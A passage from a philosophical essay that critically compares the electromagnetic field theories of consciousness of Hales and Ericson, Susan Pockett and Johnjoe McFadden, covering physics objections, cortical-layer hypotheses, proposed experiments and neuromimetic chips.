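Physicists would not put it that way, because in the Standard Model, their best theory of particles, each kind of fundamental particle has its own field. Barrett lists electrons and quarks under matter, and the photon, the particle of the electromagnetic field, under forces. An electron is a source of electromagnetic field, but it is a ripple in its own field.

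Hales and Ericson treat electrons as tiny containers of charge in a space that is otherwise all electromagnetic field. The estimate of one part in 15,000 depends on this picture. In quantum mechanics, an electron in an atom has no definite position. Its wave spreads through the whole atom and gives the atom its size, so the electron also occupies the supposedly empty part.

The solidity of matter is another problem. Hales and Ericson say that touching something is just fields meeting fields. Electrical forces do help make matter solid, but so does the exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. The principle isn't a force and doesn't follow from the equations of the electromagnetic field. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in 1967 that it keeps bulk matter from collapsing.

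Hales and Ericson also describe gravity as one of four "quadrants" of the Standard Model. The Standard Model, as usually defined, covers only the other three forces, and physicists describe gravity with general relativity. Barrett includes a graviton, a hypothetical particle of gravity, in his list, but notes that nobody has observed one and that there is no consistent set of equations for gravity at quantum scales. This mistake does not weaken C1, because gravity is negligible in the brain.

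The mistake about matter is more serious, because an argument by elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete. Hales and Ericson do allow that all four quadrants may turn out to be necessary for experience, and claim only that electromagnetism has "primacy". But that leaves more than one candidate, so they need a reason to prefer electromagnetism.

Barrett's reason is that electromagnetism is the only field with rich structure at the scale of a brain. He sets aside the matter fields because they have no structure above the quantum scale beyond the particles themselves. The nuclear forces don't reach far enough, and gravity only attracts, so it can't produce intricate structure by itself. The Higgs field, which gives particles mass, is essentially uniform. This is a better argument than Hales and Ericson's, but it depends on Barrett's assumption that consciousness is a fundamental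 property of matter, which a functionalist would reject.

### Laws about an unknown element

In the second half of their paper, which they call speculative, Hales and Ericson sketch a possible explanation. They argue that neuroscience has shown that electromagnetic fields deliver experience. They regard the lack of any account of experience in the Standard Model as an anomaly, and conclude that the model must be incomplete. Without C1, though, neuroscience has shown only that brains are conscious, and the anomaly is the same as the hard problem.

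Hales and Ericson's remedy is to divide science's descriptions of the world into two kinds. Laws of appearance, such as Newton's second law and the whole of the existing Standard Model, predict what a scientist will observe. Laws of underlying structure would describe what the universe is made of, which they call X. They don't specify X, but suggest that it might be an event, a quantum of energy or a piece of information. They warn that both kinds of law are descriptions and shouldn't be confused with the universe itself.

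They think physicists already work on candidates for X, such as the strings of string theory and the cells of cellular automata (grids in which each cell changes according to simple rules about its neighbours). They also suggest starting with integrated information theory, whose basic units they treat as another candidate. Researchers would explore large networks of X, mathematically or by computer, until they found one from which space, atoms and electromagnetic fields emerged. By comparing this network with the familiar laws, they might then see which part of the underlying structure is responsible for experience, which might suggest a general principle. If the approach fully succeeded, it would predict that conscious observers exist, and neuroscientists could then work out which proposed correlate is right.

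Hales and Ericson acknowledge that a principle is missing. They write, "We authors do not know what this principle is", and look forward to someone else finding it.

This programme fits badly with the first half of the paper, which argues that fields must be the source of experience because we are electromagnetic fields. Under the programme, the observer is only "apparently, but not actually, made of EM fields". If that is right, the field is how X looks from outside, and experience is what it is like to be X. The argument by elimination would then have identified the wrong thing, or at best a sign of where the right thing is.

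There is also some reason to doubt that the comparison would reveal much. In string theory, one vibration of a string behaves like a photon, so physicists can already derive something like electromagnetism from one candidate for X, at least on paper. They can compare the two descriptions, and nobody has found any sign of experience in the difference.

### Observers and structure

Hales and Ericson argue that a new kind of law is necessary. All scientific evidence reaches scientists through their own conscious experience, so a science of consciousness uses observation to explain how anyone can observe. They call this question-begging.

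An argument begs the question when it assumes its own conclusion. Using an ability to study that ability does not do this. Eye surgeons use their eyes to study eyes, and linguists use language to describe language. A neuroscientist who reads a brain scan does assume that conscious observers exist, but assumes nothing about why they are conscious, which is what needs explaining.

If the charge were right, it would also count against laws about X, since Hales and Ericson say that a scientist would test them with the same conscious observations. They reply that laws of underlying structure would predict the observer instead of presupposing one. But *F* = *mA* has no term for an observer either. Their argument is better where it is more modest. Scientists make their results independent of any particular person's experience, but not of human experience in general, so some features of our perception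 might remain hidden in what we take to be objective laws. That could well be true without making consciousness impossible to explain by ordinary methods.

Chalmers raises a deeper difficulty. He argues that physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change, and that one can deduce only more structure and dynamics from these. But a complete account of something's structure and dynamics seems to leave open whether there is anything it is like to be that thing, so no such account will yield experience.

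This argument seems to apply squarely to laws about X. Hales and Ericson expect to find the origin of experience in "a web of causal relations" among instances of X. Such a web is structure and dynamics, even if it is made finer or placed beneath space and time.

One possible response is that X has an experiential nature beyond its relations. Jones argues roughly this in his article with Hunt, where he proposes that consciousness is the real, hidden nature of all matter and energy, which physicists know only by its effects. Hales and Ericson could adopt a similar view, since they treat panpsychism as a placeholder for a future law. But no simulation of X would reveal such a nature, because a simulation reproduces only the relations. Hales and Ericson would have to assume the experience at the start, which is what they criticise integrated information theory for doing.

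The missing principle might instead be a basic law of the kind Chalmers has suggested, which links certain structures to certain experiences. But such a law could link experience to electromagnetic fields directly, or to patterns of neural firing, and then X would be unnecessary.

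## How the account compares with those of Pockett and McFadden

Susan Pockett and Johnjoe McFadden each published a field theory of consciousness more than a decade before Hales wrote about the subject. Both try to say which of the brain's fields are conscious, a question that Hales and Ericson leave open.

### Pockett's theory

In *The Nature of Consciousness*, Pockett (2000) proposed that consciousness is identical with certain patterns in the electromagnetic field. She thought this avoided the main objections to materialism and dualism. Many people find it hard to believe that mind is just matter, or to see how a non-physical mind could move a body. A field is not matter in the usual sense, but it does affect matter.

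Pockett's theory didn't at first say which field patterns are conscious. In *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (2012), Pockett accepted that this made the theory too vague, and proposed an answer based on the layers of the cortex. The cortex usually has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Pyramidal cells send a long dendrite up to layer 1. When synapses there become active, positive ions flow into the dendrites and leave the fluid outside slightly negative. Ions flow out again near the cell bodies and make the fluid there positive. Layer 4 has almost no pyramidal cell bodies, and the dendrites of its star-shaped cells point in all directions, so their fields largely cancel.

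Pockett hypothesises that a conscious field is negative at the surface of the cortex, positive in layers 2 and 3, neutral in layer 4, and positive again below that. She considers something like this shape necessary for experience but not sufficient. She suggests that differences in depth structure distinguish sight from hearing, and that differences across the surface, over 1 to 3 millimetres, distinguish one sight from another.

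Pockett started from the fact that the areas of cortex that start movements have no layer 4, and she argues that people are not conscious of starting their movements. In 2009 Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of awake patients during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients felt an intention to move, and with stronger stimulation believed they had moved when they hadn't. When they stimulated motor areas further forward, patients did move but firmly denied it. These results fit Pockett's hypothesis well, but they are a weak test of it because she designed it around this kind of unawareness.

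Pockett also predicts that a sensory signal becomes conscious only once feedback from other areas reaches layer 1 of the cortex, not when the signal first arrives through layer 4. Experiments on vision support this. A magnetic pulse to the primary visual cortex about a tenth of a second after a stimulus can remove awareness of it, even though the person can still respond to it. But many theories that don't involve fields also require feedback. A more distinctive prediction is that only nervous systems with six-layered cortex can be conscious, which would exclude birds and octopuses.

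### McFadden's cemi field theory

McFadden calls his theory the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) starts from the binding problem, which is how the brain unites features that it processes separately. Crick and Koch had tried to solve this problem with synchronised neural firing.

He compares neurons to a logic gate that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The gate combines information over time, so the inputs may have changed by the time the output appears, and both inputs cannot be recovered from the output alone. He argues that neurons have the same limitation, so no physical state of the neurons holds all the information together. In a field, by contrast, the contributions of many sources overlap at the same moment. He concludes that only a field can hold the unified information we experience.

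For this to work, neurons have to fire in step, so that their fields add up instead of cancelling. The combined field acts on voltage-sensitive ion channels in neurons that are already close to firing. Their firing leads to speech and movement, and McFadden thinks we experience the field's influence as free will. A few synchronised neurons produce too weak a field to affect others, but beyond some number the field draws in more neurons, which strengthen it further. This feedback could also explain why awareness of a faint stimulus tends to appear suddenly.

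McFadden also explains how practice makes a skill automatic. In his account, someone learning the piano needs small pushes from the field to hit the right notes. Neurons that repeatedly fire together become more strongly connected, and eventually the connections produce the movement without the field's help. The skill is then unconscious, and thinking about it gets in the way.

McFadden's main evidence is that awareness correlates with neural synchrony. In one experiment, monkeys pulled a lever when a visual target disappeared. Spiking in the first two visual areas did not track what the monkeys saw, but slow rhythms in the local field potential did. This result is a problem for anyone who ties experience to the firing rate in those areas, but it doesn't favour fields over neurons, because the same rhythms reflect activity at synapses.

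I don't think the argument from binding works. The field at any point is a sum, and you can't recover the parts from a sum any more than you can recover the gate's inputs from its output. A total of 5 could be 2 plus 3 or 1 plus 4. The whole field contains more information, but that information is spread over different places, which was the objection to neurons. McFadden compares the field to a wifi signal that a phone can pick up anywhere. But the phone has to record how the signal changes over time to get any content from it, and he says integration over time is not enough.

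He also argues that we can follow only one train of thought because all thoughts share one field, where they interfere like ripples from two stones in a pond. But ripples pass through each other and continue unchanged, and many radio stations can broadcast at once. Any conflict would have to come from how neurons respond to the total field.

### The three theories side by side

| | Hales and Ericson | Pockett | McFadden |
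|---|---|---|---|
| What is conscious? | The brain's field, which on their view includes its matter | Certain spatial patterns in the field | Information in the field, as opposed to matter |
| What separates conscious from unconscious fields? | They leave this to other theories | A layered shape with a neutral zone, plus something unknown | Enough strength to alter firing, and complex information |
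| Does the field act on the brain? | Yes | Yes, but by 2012 not as a direct cause of behaviour | Yes, and we experience this as free will |
| What would test the theory? | Comparing a copy of the brain's fields with a computer model | Cancelling the field while synapses keep working | Applying shaped fields, and ultimately building a conscious machine |

McFadden describes his view as a dualism of matter and energy, and illustrates it by moving from one side of *E* = *mc*² to the other. Hales rejects this contrast between matter and field. When Hunt compared the brain to the trunk and branches of a tree and its field to the leaves, Hales replied that the trunk and branches are field too. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) accepts that particles of matter are ultimately oscillations of fields. This is closer to standard physics than Hales's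 version, but McFadden must then explain why the electromagnetic field is special. He appeals to its reach, since an electron's wave typically extends over about a nanometre, which is enough to unite information within a molecule but not across a brain.

McFadden criticises other theories for using arbitrary thresholds. He separates conscious fields from the rest by a threshold that researchers can measure, which is whether the field is strong enough to affect neural firing. This can't be sufficient for consciousness, because fields in the cerebellum can silence neighbouring cells, yet the cerebellum seems to contribute little or nothing to experience. People also often lose consciousness in seizures despite the strong fields. McFadden replies that the synchrony of a seizure carries no information about the world, and he also requires a conscious field to be complex and able to communicate.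 His reply is reasonable, but he doesn't say how much complexity is enough.

Pockett's account handles the cerebellum better, since the cerebellum lacks the layers she requires. But her rule also excludes much of the anterior cingulate cortex, which has no layer 4. Richard Ambron, another field theorist, argues that synchronised electromagnetic waves in this region sustain the consciousness of pain. Hales and Ericson could accept either Pockett's view or Ambron's.

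### Whether the field does anything

Pockett changed her mind about whether consciousness acts back on the brain. In the preface to her 2000 book, she promised evidence that it does, but two years later she raised an objection to her own theory. The fields she considers conscious weaken with the cube of distance and fade out within a few millimetres. They therefore can't reach the neurons that directly control muscles, which are in the spinal cord, and most of them are also too far from the motor areas that drive those neurons.

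For a while Pockett thought this might be fatal to her theory. By 2012, she had given up the assumption that consciousness directly causes voluntary behaviour. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, brain activity leading to a spontaneous movement began about 350 milliseconds before people said they had decided to move. Later researchers misled people about when they had moved, and the reported time of the decision shifted too. Pockett concludes that people don't experience starting a movement, but work out afterwards that they must have started it.

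Pockett goes further than she needs to, because distance rules out only a direct effect of the field on the motor areas. A field can still affect nearby neurons, which can then send ordinary spikes to those areas. McFadden's account uses this kind of indirect effect. He estimates that one neuron's field reaches only about 80 micrometres, and relies on chains of synchronised neurons to carry its influence further.

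Hunt gives the field a much larger role. Under what he calls the strong field hypothesis, the field is the mind, and spikes may do little more than supply it with energy. In his weaker version, the field arises from spiking but exists almost independently. Hales replied that deleting the ion channels would eliminate both ephaptic coupling and the EEG. Barrett had made a similar point in 2014, when he objected to the idea that a slab of cortex with its connections cut could still communicate with the rest of the brain through its field. He argued that cutting the connections would also change the field.

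Hales shows in his reply that the field depends on the channels, but it could still have dynamics of its own, as a flame does even though it depends on its fuel. A better reason to doubt Hunt is that the brain's field changes too slowly to become independent of its sources. Even in brain tissue, a field that oscillates 100 times a second has a wavelength of hundreds of metres, so it can't travel around the skull as a separate wave and instead follows the charges and currents from moment to moment.

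### Testing the theories

Pockett's best test is to try to remove the field without disturbing the neural activity. An electrode in the cortex would measure the local field potential, and an amplifier would feed in just enough current to cancel it as it arose. She expects the synapses to keep working, because most of their channels respond to chemicals rather than voltage. If the experience disappeared, the simplest explanation would be that the field is the experience. She suggests eventually trying this on people with chronic pain, who might benefit and could say whether the pain had gone.

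Speech depends on neurons, so if cancelling the field left all firing unchanged, the patient would give the same report whether or not the pain had gone. If the report changed, some firing must have changed too, and a critic could say that the change in firing removed the pain. The experiment would still be worth doing, because a changed report with unchanged firing in the treated area would count against theories that locate the experience in that firing, though not against those that locate it further downstream.

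McFadden predicts that suitably shaped external fields will strengthen or suppress a person's response to a stimulus, but someone who thinks consciousness is neural firing could expect the same. McFadden now says that only a synthetic consciousness would definitively prove a theory, but he also asks how anyone could verify that it was conscious. Hales and Ericson want to compare artificial tissue that has the brain's fields with a model that leaves them out. This could show what the fields contribute to signalling, but there would be the same problem of verifying whether the tissue was conscious.

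### Objections to all three

Sanfey (2023), in *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*, reviews the evidence for field theories and concludes that it supports some role for fields, but that none of it proves consciousness is in the fields rather than in the systems that produce them. This seems right. For example, McFadden cites research by Pinotsis and Miller in which the neurons that held a memory varied from trial to trial while the brain's electric field stayed more stable. But a stable overall pattern of neural activity would explain this result equally well, since a total is often steadier than its parts.

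Pockett would reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation, and McFadden would reply that neurons cannot unify information. Hales and Ericson would rely on their claim that neurons are themselves fields, but this gives no special support to the field that neural activity produces as the basis of consciousness.

The unity of consciousness supports field theories less than it seems to. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and some patients then seem to have two separate streams of consciousness. If a single field made consciousness single, the operation should have less effect. McFadden replies that fields are local, and that synchronised networks running through the fibres normally link the two sides. That explains the patients, but it makes the neural connections responsible for unity. The field alone can't explain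 unity because, as McFadden says, there is only one electromagnetic field in the universe.

Barrett complains that earlier field theories, including those of Pockett and McFadden, do not connect physical properties with features of experience. This is a little unfair, since McFadden had tried to explain the unity of experience and Pockett had made suggestions about the senses. But none of the three explains why one field should feel like red and another like pain. Barrett hopes that the structure of integrated information in the field will provide the connection.

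Pockett compares the more basic question of why any pattern should be conscious to asking why certain arrangements of atoms have the features of matter. She expects the idea to seem natural once there is enough evidence. Physicists can explain hardness and melting from the behaviour of atoms, which is part of why people believe in atoms, but nobody can yet explain pain from the shape of a field.

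### Artificial systems

Like Kitchener and Hales, Hales and Ericson object that a computer model of a brain discards the brain's physics. The computer also has fields, but its fields have no fixed relation to the brain tissue's, so if experience depends on the brain's fields, the model could lack it. They propose a chip that would physically generate fields with the same structure as a neuron's. In 2022 they could find no existing example. Hales (2020) describes the concept in a preprint, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, and says that a large enough version should produce signals like an EEG.

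When Hunt interviewed him around 2025, Hales showed a copper and plastic prototype of a piece of membrane, 20,000 times life size. It lacked the ion-channel part because he had built it to test leakage and capacitance. He had not yet finished the chip, and he did not claim that a robot with one would be conscious.

Pockett predicts that the right field patterns will be conscious "whatever generates them". She would measure the shape of a conscious field and reproduce it, without necessarily copying the membrane.

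McFadden holds that conventional computers will never be conscious, however fast they become. In 2025 he outlined a hybrid in which logic circuits would generate a field and respond to it, but he called the design "very sketchy" and has not built it. The nearest thing to a working example is a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex developed in the 1990s by repeatedly selecting the circuits that best distinguished two tones. After 5,000 generations, the chip relied on some components that had no wired connection to its inputs or outputs and apparently affected the rest of the circuit through electromagnetic coupling. There is no evidence that the chip consciously experienced the tones it distinguished.
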